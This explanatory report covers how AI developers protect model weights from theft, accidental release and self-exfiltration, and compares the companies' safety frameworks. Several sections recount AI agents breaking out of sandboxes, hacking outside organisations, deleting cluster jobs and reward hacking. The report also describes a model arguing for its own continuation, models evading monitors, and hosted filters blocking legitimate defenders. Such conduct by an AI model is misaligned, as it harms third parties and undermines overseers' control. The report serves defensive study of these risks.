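If the colleague who published Heron had been able to send it questions but not read its files, the accidental upload could not have happened. Developers need to restrict programs' access as well as people's. A developer's servers have many automated accounts with their own passwords, and an agent repairing those servers may come across one of these passwords, as Heron did. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to its weights, meaning access that stays open whether or not anyone needs it.

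A company can instead grant temporary access to the weights. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic described a system in which an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. A thief who has bribed one employee would still need the second person's approval. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations from unapproved devices or network locations, which makes a stolen password less useful. These device and location checks are less effective against a model trying to steal its own weights, because it may already be working on an approved machine.

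A second approver adds little security if they don't check requests closely. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its staff appeared to do a weak job of checking Claude Code's commands, probably because nearly all the commands were harmless and people had become less careful. Requests to read the weights should be much rarer, so approvers have less reason to treat them as routine.

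Encryption in storage protects the weights on a stolen disk or an exposed backup, because the files are unreadable without the key. But computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder on one of those computers might read them from its memory. Encryption in use, also called confidential computing, reduces this risk because the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. RAND recommended confidential computing in 2024. Neither kind of encryption helps if an employee publishes a decrypted copy. Encryption helps against self-exfiltration only while the model's agents cannot get the keys. This is a good reason to replace keys after any intrusion, as OpenAI began to do in July.

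Vetting can keep out some people who would steal, but according to prosecutors, Linwei Ding worked at Google for three years before he took anything. Developers therefore also need ways to detect threats from staff after hiring them. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included a programme that encourages staff to report worries about insiders (Anthropic, 2026). In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the industry needs new forms of vetting, because US security clearances take too long for AI companies and many of their technical staff are not US citizens. She also wants developers to treat models as a new kind of insider. Developers can't do background checks on a new model, so they have to rely on testing its behaviour and limiting what it can access.

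### Isolated networks

An isolated network has no connection to the internet. An air gap is the strictest form, with no connection to any outside network. A remote attacker then can't connect to it, and a model inside has no route to outside computers. Staff can still carry files out by hand, and someone has to move approved releases across the gap.

Isolation fails if people overlook a connection. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access, but they reached it through the shared server that supplied their software packages. In Anthropic's case, someone had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later wrote that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

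Extra layers of security help most when they fail independently. If two independent layers each fail in one run out of 100, both fail in one run out of 10,000. But if both depend on the same server, a single flaw there can defeat both, and the second layer adds almost nothing.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models' hacking skills to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision and without internet access. Anthropic also asks them to check that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to finish it, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

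Isolating a test environment is much easier than isolating the systems where a developer trains its models and serves its customers. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep its weights on air-gapped networks. A year later, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed the first phase of its research on them from May to the end of September 2026. Thiergart thinks that no containment could hold a superintelligent model indefinitely, but that strong containment would give people time to find better solutions.

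### Egress limits and the size of the weights

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. It works because weights are far larger than most of what a secure system needs to send out. At about four bytes per token, a connection of one megabit per second can carry roughly 30,000 tokens of plain text every second, but it would take months to transfer the weights of a large model.

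The time needed to transfer a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

| Speed limit | 1 terabyte | Compressed to half a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
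| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |

Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 would halve the file size and therefore every transfer time, though it usually makes the model's answers somewhat worse. The developer can restore the original transfer times by halving the speed limit, so compression weakens the measure without defeating it. The safest limit is based on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

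The right limit also depends on how quickly the developer would notice a transfer. If that takes ten days, which was Mandiant's median for noticing an intrusion, the developer has to keep total outgoing traffic below about 9 megabits per second to stop a 1-terabyte file from leaving in that time. For the half-size file, the limit is 4.6 megabits per second. Slowing a transfer only helps if someone is watching for it, because an unnoticed transfer will still finish, whether it takes 13 minutes or 93 days.

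An egress limit works best against self-exfiltration. A model can't physically remove a disk, so unless a person helps it, it has to send its weights over the network, no faster than the developer allows.

Limits on network traffic don't stop an insider from carrying a disk out of the building. Model weights can be moved this way. The weights of OpenAI's o3, for example, were carried to Los Alamos in briefcases, with permission. Against insiders, developers depend more on two-person approval, physical security, and keeping readable copies off machines that staff can physically access.

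A mistaken upload goes through a channel that the developer has opened on purpose. A company that publishes open-weight models has to allow transfers of hundreds of gigabytes to download sites. If an employee picks Heron's folder by mistake, the transfer looks like any other release. To stop it, the company has to check which files are being sent.

### Release gates

A release gate blocks an upload until the required checks are complete. Some checks concern the files, and others concern the decision to release.

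A program can compare the files with a list the company has approved and block anything of an unexpected type or size. This would probably have caught the source map in Claude Code in March 2026, because a 60-megabyte file of that kind did not belong in the package. It would probably also have caught the extra material that an Nvidia employee uploaded to Hugging Face. A tired person skimming file names could miss either.

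The other kind of check confirms that the safety tests are complete and the right people have approved the release. Microsoft required this when its researchers published WizardLM-2, but they could upload the model without meeting the requirement. The check has to control the ability to upload, for instance by storing the download site's password in the release system instead of giving it to researchers.

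A developer can also use a gate to decide who may use a model that stays on its own servers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, describes how Anthropic held back Mythos 5 after tests showed a large gain in hacking ability. Anthropic released the same weights to the public, under the name Fable 5, only when it had broader filters ready. That gate did not protect the weights, since customers never receive them.

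Like a gate on files, some technical controls work against more than one threat. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview lists a restriction that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's secure area. Of the ten controls on that list, this one is the most directly useful against mistakes, and it would also block a thief or a model that tried the same thing. The update also describes automatic tests of changes to infrastructure code, which can catch both honest errors and deliberate changes. For example, they can check that two machines that shouldn't exchange data still can't.

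A release gate doesn't stop a thief, who doesn't use the release process, but it helps in the case Goedecke describes, where a model arranges its own open-weight release. This works only if a person or a separate system approves the release and the agent trying to upload the model can't give that approval itself.

### Noticing a loss and stopping it

Logs record who opened which files and how much data moved, and detection software searches them for unusual patterns. Decoys are more precise. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights, which no legitimate task requires opening, so the security team has good reason to investigate any person or agent that opens them. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires. Decoys do little about accidental release, because someone who publishes the wrong folder wasn't looking for weights.

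Monitoring can't help with activity it doesn't cover. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log the AI use of the employee the agent was working for, so it found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. The same gap in logging would be more serious in a case of theft or self-exfiltration, because copying a model leaves no files missing.

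Staff also have to act on alerts. OpenAI's staff received one on June 27 and let the test continue. Under new rules in its technical report, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags worrying behaviour by a model. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

If OpenAI's staff needed the full hour to stop a transfer of weights, the egress limit would determine whether the whole model got out. In one hour, a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry 4.5 terabytes, more than four times the size of the 1-terabyte model. A connection of 100 megabits per second can carry only 45 gigabytes, and a copy with less than 5 percent of the model would not run.

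Shutdown is slow when a developer doesn't know everywhere a model is running. OpenAI received its alert on July 19 and stopped the hacking test the next day. It took until July 25 to stop all training and use of the research model, and until July 29 to find and shut down one more version from the same family. In August, OpenAI was still developing tools that would let staff stop test runs across the company by type of agent or task.

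A quick response can't make up for late detection. Anthropic contained the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then unauthorised users had been able to access the model for about two weeks.

Tracing and takedown measures apply after the weights have left. Putting a different watermark in each outside recipient's copy may deter recipients from passing the model on, and the watermark can serve as evidence in court. A developer can also save time by agreeing on emergency contacts in advance with the main download sites and with the cloud companies that could switch off a self-exfiltrated copy.

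### Training the model not to try

Alignment training is meant to make a model less likely to attempt an escape. An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 suggests that training can greatly affect this likelihood. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks where it could score well by cheating instead of doing the work. In simulated tests, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

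Another AI model simulated all the tools in these tests, so the experiment is evidence of what the model was inclined to do, not of whether its attacks would have worked. Anthropic doesn't mention any attempt to copy weights. Still, an agent that will attack outside systems for a better score might also copy itself if that helped it finish a task.

One measure is to repair the tasks that models train on. In April 2026, Anthropic paused changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems, including ways for models to cheat. Some faulty tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

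Clear instructions also help. In preliminary tests, OpenAI gave agents the hacking tasks together with the instructions and software from its public products, and found that they could be more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. If a model is told it has no access but finds that it does, it may doubt whether the systems it reaches are real.

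### What Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed

Anthropic announced its egress limits in May 2025, among more than 100 new security controls. It called them preliminary, and its fuller report described them as more experimental than the other controls. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that taking the weights out undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise "significantly compromised" its systems. Its February 2026 risk report says only that the limits make it "more time-consuming and detectable" to take out weights of several terabytes. None of these documents gives the speed limit, so outsiders can't work out whether a transfer would take hours or months.

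Anthropic designed these controls to stop thieves, mainly criminals and corporate spies. The egress limits, however, should work even better against a model. In the April update, the company acknowledged that its blocking measures, including weight security, did not directly target the ways its own model might cause harm, though it expected them to make some of those harder. It also noted that Mythos Preview occasionally received relatively sensitive internal access, which increased the risk of exposing data.

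By August 2026, Anthropic had added a stricter rule that blocked all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, so that each connection needed explicit permission. An egress limit only caps how much data can leave, so the default block adds control over where it can go. The change was part of a company-wide effort that began in April, when Anthropic judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. As part of that effort, it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

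OpenAI's security changes after July 2026 are mostly meant to contain its own agents. OpenAI reported in August that it was restricting outgoing connections from its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk test runs are not allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another system, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Two separate layers of network controls enforce this, and OpenAI designed them so that a program running inside cannot change its own limits. OpenAI also uses detectors on approved connections to catch unusually large transfers and data leaving without permission.

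OpenAI now requires that high-risk code written by models run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that separate a program from the real one. It is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to cover every case where a model has access to tools. OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

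These changes should also make theft harder, because an intruder on a research cluster would face the same network limits as an agent. They do little about accidental release, which played no part in the July incident. OpenAI describes detectors for large transfers but, like Anthropic, gives no figure for how much data can leave.

### What outsiders have been able to verify

Outsiders have mostly been able to check documents and, in a few cases, the behaviour of models. They have published much less about whether the controls on weights work. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing work on RAND's SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some were well below that. She presented this as her own estimate because no public source gives the companies' levels.

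In its May 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that outside auditors had examined an early design of its new controls and suggested important improvements, but it did not describe the improvements. Anthropic also holds several general security certifications, which are some evidence of orderly practices but don't show how long it would take to get the weights out.

METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, so it could assess arguments that the public can't see. In the exercise described earlier, a METR researcher also tested Anthropic's monitors, but not the protection of the weights.

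The public has less information. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls on the company's model weights but redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. Readers therefore can't tell whether the egress limit has a hidden caveat, though it is reasonable to withhold details that would help an attacker. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in September that Anthropic had not released the logs he had requested. He had also asked how many times in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers, and received no answer.

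OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention an outside test of the finished controls described above. OpenAI's own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board oversaw the changes. According to OpenAI's summary, the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers it hired helped to validate its understanding of the July incident. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues say the researchers covered June 26 to July 13, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13. Both accounts end on July 13, before OpenAI introduced the changes.

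Even a successful test would not show that security controls will remain sufficient. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Outsiders could still learn much more without making the weights less secure. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers let an outside group use non-public information, and METR found that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. In a similar arrangement for weight security, an auditor could, with the developer's permission, try to send out a harmless file as large as the weights and publish only how much of it left before someone stopped the transfer. The auditor could also submit a harmless but unapproved file to the release system, and could separately time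 how long staff take to shut down every copy of a test model.

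## Where the measures work against each other

Some security measures reduce one threat and increase another. A developer that tightly restricts access to its model's weights makes theft harder, but may shut out researchers who could discover that the model is misaligned. Better design almost removes some of these conflicts, but others require the developer to choose which threat to prioritize.

### When safeguards blocked a defender

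Hugging Face ran into this kind of conflict while investigating the July 2026 attack. It had noticed the intrusion through a detection system that uses language models to sort security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then wanted to use AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models hosted by their developers, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), which cites Hugging Face's later account.

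Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials in it left the company. Anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's permission, which made GLM-5.2 useful here but also means nobody can recall such a model.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argues that limits on hosted models may be making people less safe, because attackers can use open-weight models and train away any refusals. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. It adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

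The evidence better supports the narrower lesson. Hugging Face knows which of its requests the filters blocked, but nobody knows how many attackers have given up because of the same filters. The attack on Hugging Face was also unusual because OpenAI had switched off the agents' safeguards for a test, so it provides little evidence of how easily criminals get around safeguards.

Developers can reduce the conflict by vetting defenders in advance. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. Wijk and colleagues ran into the same hacking filters when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack, until OpenAI gave them a version without those filters. But vetting takes time that a company under attack doesn't have, and a thief who takes over a vetted account gets a less restricted model.

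### AI agents that guard the systems

AI agents help against thieves because they can check far more alerts and software than staff can. OpenAI has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its critical infrastructure since July and is working towards agents that test its defences continuously. Anthropic has had its models probe its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview.

The same work could help a misaligned model exfiltrate itself or operate unnoticed inside the company. An agent that searches a network for ways out produces a list of them, and an agent that sorts alerts learns what triggers them.

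*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating such models as insiders. The memo is about US government agencies, which now run AI models on classified networks. Under the usual definition, an insider has authorised access and does harm with it, intentionally or not. A model can meet both conditions, but most existing rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel" and may not cover it. The memo recommends testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if the model gets past the tests and monitors.

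Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from that of people. A developer can test a model thousands of times and read its written reasoning, which no employer can do with staff. Models are a greater risk than people in another respect, because copies of one model probably have the same flaws. If one copy of Heron asks to open the weight store and a second copy approves, the developer does not have two independent approvals.

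Narrow permissions remove most of the conflict for detection and testing. An agent that looks for intruders has to read logs, but it doesn't need to change them or open the weights. An agent that tests defences can attack a replica of the network that contains fake weights.

The conflict remains for agents that respond to attacks. An agent that can close accounts and change network rules by itself can keep up with an attacking agent, but it could also lock out the staff who would stop it. Requiring a person to approve every step makes the agent safer but slower. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked possible security projects. They put detailed permission rules for agents third in importance, which suggests they did not regard the problem as solved.

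### Restricted weights and outside researchers

Giving only a few people access to the weights reduces the risk of both theft and accidental release. It can also leave misalignment undiscovered, so the developer may underestimate the risk of self-exfiltration.

After the July attack, for example, OpenAI locked away the research model that did most of the hacking. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not question it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Wijk's team could read what the agents had done, but could not change the circumstances to see whether the model would have behaved better or worse.

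They had supervised access over three visits, during which they read unredacted transcripts and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They had no direct access to the company's infrastructure, so they depended on staff to supply the data. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set and covered nearly all the agents that had used the message board.

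Most tests for misalignment don't require a copy of the weights. Researchers can learn a lot by sending a model questions and tasks, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company discussed a review in which METR would get all the transcripts and could also run the models involved. Some research does need the weights, such as inspecting what happens inside the network while the model works, but outsiders could do this on the developer's computers and take away only their results.

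Supervised access therefore removes most of the security conflict, although each visitor is one more insider to guard against. The visitors are still not fully independent, because the company decides whom to invite and for how long. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. For commercial reasons, it also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting decisions.

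### Secrecy about security

A developer that publishes details of its defences helps thieves plan around them, but if it publishes nothing, other developers are more likely to repeat its accidents and to overlook the same misbehaviour in their own models.

Events in the summer of 2026 strongly support disclosure. Anthropic began to review its old tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The review covered 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. Evidence of the earliest had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed.

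Private sharing matters as well. On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found among its agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. By then at least a week had passed since the agents' first problematic behaviour, and Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, as The Decoder reported. The two security teams would probably have made the connection sooner if they had shared their findings earlier.

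Information can also fail to reach the people who need it within a company. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the server failure in early July did not know about the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI attributes this to weaknesses in how it passed on warnings. Strict limits on who may know about an incident could have the same effect.

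Staged disclosure removes much of the conflict. OpenAI reported the flaws in its package server to JFrog, which makes the software, so that JFrog could fix them. OpenAI did not publicly name the product until July 28, a week after disclosing the incident. Anthropic published accounts of its three incidents but held back most transcripts to protect the organisations affected. Once a developer has closed an exposed folder, explaining how it became public gives a thief little help. Decoy locations and the exact settings of an egress limit can stay secret for as long as the developer uses them.

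Developers need a confidential channel for flaws that take a long time to fix and for theft inquiries, where publicity may warn the thief. The experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked trusted systems for sharing incidents and threat intelligence second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, a security company that sells audits. Anthropic's three incidents took place in Irregular's test environment. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from their recommendations, though this conflict of interest applies more to their call for audits than to incident sharing.

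Even a good channel depends on companies choosing to use it. Secrecy also protects them from embarrassment and lawsuits, and outsiders usually can't tell why a company redacted something.

### Dangerous tests with the safeguards off

Developers switch off safeguards in some tests to measure the model rather than its filters. The results also show what a thief could do with a stolen copy. These tests also put a model that is good at hacking and less restricted than usual in an environment that may have a security flaw. So developers learn more about all three threats but increase the risk of a sandbox breakout.

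Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A rate that low still produces accidents when developers run such tests many thousands of times. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, which was available for about an hour, and 15 real computers downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in all three incidents.

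Measuring a model's hacking skill requires turning off only the safeguards that would change its score. Trained refusals and filters on hacking requests change the score because they stop the model from attempting the task. A monitor that ends a run only when the model leaves the permitted area doesn't change the score of a model that stays inside it. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents but had not extended this monitoring to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, although it could have done so and still measured the models' hacking skill.

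Both companies have since added monitoring of this kind. Anthropic's new classifier is a program that checks a model's actions for attempts to break out of a test environment. It blocks suspicious actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all tests and all reinforcement learning (training by reward) where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

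If a model loses reward during training whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, it may learn to avoid the monitor instead of behaving better. Anthropic therefore modified its classifier before using it in training.

These changes greatly reduce the conflict but don't remove it. A developer can only find out whether a model can break out of a sandbox by letting it try. For such trials, Anthropic recommends putting a second sandbox around the first. Some other tests need a real internet connection to be realistic, so they can't have an outer sandbox. The developer then has to rely on quickly noticing when the model goes beyond its task.

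### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Each preserved model is one more that someone could steal or that staff could release by mistake.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four reasons for accepting this, including that some users value particular models and that researchers can learn from old ones. More speculatively, Anthropic also thinks models might have morally relevant preferences about their own retirement.

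The remaining reason to preserve a model's weights is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred to do this ethically, but misbehaved when the scenario left it no ethical option. A model that expects to be deleted has more to gain from copying itself out than one that expects its developer to keep its weights. If this reasoning is right, preserving weights lowers the risk of self-exfiltration but raises the risks of theft and accidental release.

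The benefit is uncertain because a model would have to know about the promise, believe it, and care more about its stored weights than about staying in use. The announcement cites no test of whether the promise changes a model's behaviour. In the 2024 experiment with Claude 3 Opus, the threat was retraining, which an archived copy of the old weights would not have prevented. The promise is also irrelevant to a model that copies itself to finish a task. *Model weight preservation*, from Meditations on Digital Minds, calls the commitment a good precedent but doubts its value as a direct intervention.

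The extra theft risk is usually small, because open-weight models soon become more capable than a retired model. It is larger for models that Anthropic used only internally, whose abilities and training data outsiders may know little about.

Anthropic can reduce the risk further by storing the files encrypted on machines with no network connection and dividing the key among several people. This would be impractical for a model in daily use, but hardly anyone needs a retired one. Over many years, the greater danger may be that staff forget a copy or let its protection go out of date. The promise also does not cover who would guard the archive if the company closed.

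Offline storage isn't possible for a retired model that customers still use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying subscribers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Its weights therefore have to stay on connected servers, where Anthropic must protect them like those of any current model. Anthropic has not promised to keep later models available after retirement, since the cost rises with each one it keeps running.

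### Watching an intruder or stopping a model

A security team that discovers a thief may watch for a while before acting. If it closes one stolen account immediately, the thief learns that someone has noticed and may switch to another route that the team hasn't found. By waiting, the team may discover the other routes and who is behind the theft.

Waiting adds much less evidence when a model is misbehaving. The developer already knows which model it is, can save a record of its reasoning, and can run it again later in isolation. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed most of the July attack from saved files, weeks after it ended. But every further hour gives the model time to find more passwords or to reach its weights.

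Operators can stop a system without destroying the evidence. When OpenAI took its compromised package server offline on July 5, it preserved the server's storage for investigators. Its mistake was to resume testing two days later, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI now plans clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also building a system that automatically ends a test if staff don't respond to an alert.

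The two approaches conflict most at the beginning, when staff don't know which kind of case they have. Hugging Face could not say on July 16 which model had attacked it, let alone who was running it. Suppose an alarm shows that an account at Heron's developer is opening files near the weight store at two in the morning. A thief or Heron itself might be using the account.

The developer can pause all its own agents and keep watching the account. If the activity stops, one of the agents was probably responsible. If it continues, the cause is more likely to be an outsider, or a small program that an agent left running. The pause interrupts some work but reveals very little to an outside thief. If weights have already started to leave, staff should cut the connection whoever is responsible, because further watching would not bring the files back.

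This procedure works less well when a thief is directing the developer's own agent, because the pause alerts the thief. Watching is also becoming riskier in ordinary theft cases. A person who breaks into a network may take days to explore it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out thousands of actions in one weekend. If thieves use agents like these, a security team may have only minutes to watch before it has to act.

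## Checking which threats a company's safety framework covers

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they look for in their models and the protection they add when they find them. A framework can be strict about theft and contain nothing on accidental release, so each threat needs its own check. Four questions cover most of the work:

1. Whom does the company plan to protect the weights against?
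2. Whom does it leave out?
3. What triggers stronger protection?
4. Who checks that the protection is in place?

Safety frameworks change quickly, so it helps to check the date first. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

### The four frameworks in outline

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the newest of the four. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* are a few months older. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest. OpenAI was preparing a replacement in August 2026, so it is worth checking for a newer version before relying on the OpenAI row in the table.

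| Company | Version and date | Areas that can trigger protection | Protection against people | The model as a threat | Who decides or reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes work, automated research | "Most attackers" today; the strongest states only in its advice to the industry | Has its own threshold, for sabotage | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
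| OpenAI | 2, April 15, 2025 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | Security controls once a model reaches "High" ability | Hacking ability triggers safeguards against misalignment; self-replication is a research topic | Management, on the advice of an internal group |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Misuse; misalignment and automated AI research | Insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing, for misuse risks | Shares a category with automated AI research | Mostly the company itself |
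| Meta | 2, 2026 | Chemistry and biology, hacking, loss of control | Applies even to models that Meta publishes, which nobody has to steal | Loss of control, new in version 2 | Meta publishes Safety & Preparedness Reports |

Companies often keep detailed controls in other documents, so a protection missing from this table may still exist. OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, but the company still bases its decisions on the Preparedness Framework.

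### Anthropic's plans and its advice to others

Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so quoting them as the company's own plans would credit it with commitments it hasn't made.

| Threat | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
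|---|---|---|
| Outside thieves | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, and research defences against "the world's best-resourced attackers" | Roughly RAND's SL4 for models that could replace top weapons experts or automate research |
| Insiders | Keep central logs of AI development and search them for worrying behaviour | Make sure that even people with "maximal levels of access", including the chief executive, can't use models to cause a catastrophe |
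| Accidental release of weights | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| The model itself | Report on its abilities, tendencies and monitoring, and search the same logs for worrying behaviour by models | Make a strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |

Anthropic's policy doesn't mention self-exfiltration by name. It would count as sabotage if it made a catastrophe more likely, but the measures Anthropic recommends against sabotage are restricting and monitoring models, reviewing code, and testing what models can and tend to do. The policy covers theft of weights under its other three thresholds but not under the sabotage threshold. Anthropic's August risk report fills part of this gap by listing weight security among the measures that can block its own models.

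### Insiders outside the standard

Anthropic's current protections build on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic describes the aim as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Neither the Roadmap nor version 3.4 of the policy defines "most attackers".

The definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that develop new attacks for a particular target, insiders who work for a state, and "sophisticated" insiders.

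An insider counts as "sophisticated" if they have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, even if they aren't a trained spy. The engineer who sold Heron would qualify if he could request such access. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders, so it covered only the employees least able to take the weights.

Until May 2025, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the policy's list of changes, Anthropic gives two reasons for widening the exclusion. First, the biological and chemical weapons scenarios it was guarding against involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a jailbreak, a way of talking a model past its safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause that, and that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. Second, for automated AI research,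 the danger it had in mind was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

Critics replied that the excluded group was larger than Anthropic implied. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centres for AI developers, and some of their executives could get physical access to the machines that process the weights with little difficulty.

Anthropic's first reason holds if the thief keeps the weights secret, because very few people then get an unrestricted model. But a single insider could also publish the weights, and then anyone could download them and remove the safeguards. The number of possible thieves also matters less than their opportunity, since one successful theft is enough. The second reason shows that Anthropic was more worried about its models than about its staff, but not that insiders are harmless.

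The standard excludes these insiders, so Anthropic does not claim that its defences can withstand them. They still need two-person approval to access the weights.

### The strongest states and the problem of acting alone

Anthropic's main reason for not promising SL4 is that safety depends on what all leading developers do. It argues that if it paused to build stronger defences while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, Google DeepMind similarly considers security effective only if the whole industry adopts it.

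Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by an Anthropic employee who worked on the change, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments.

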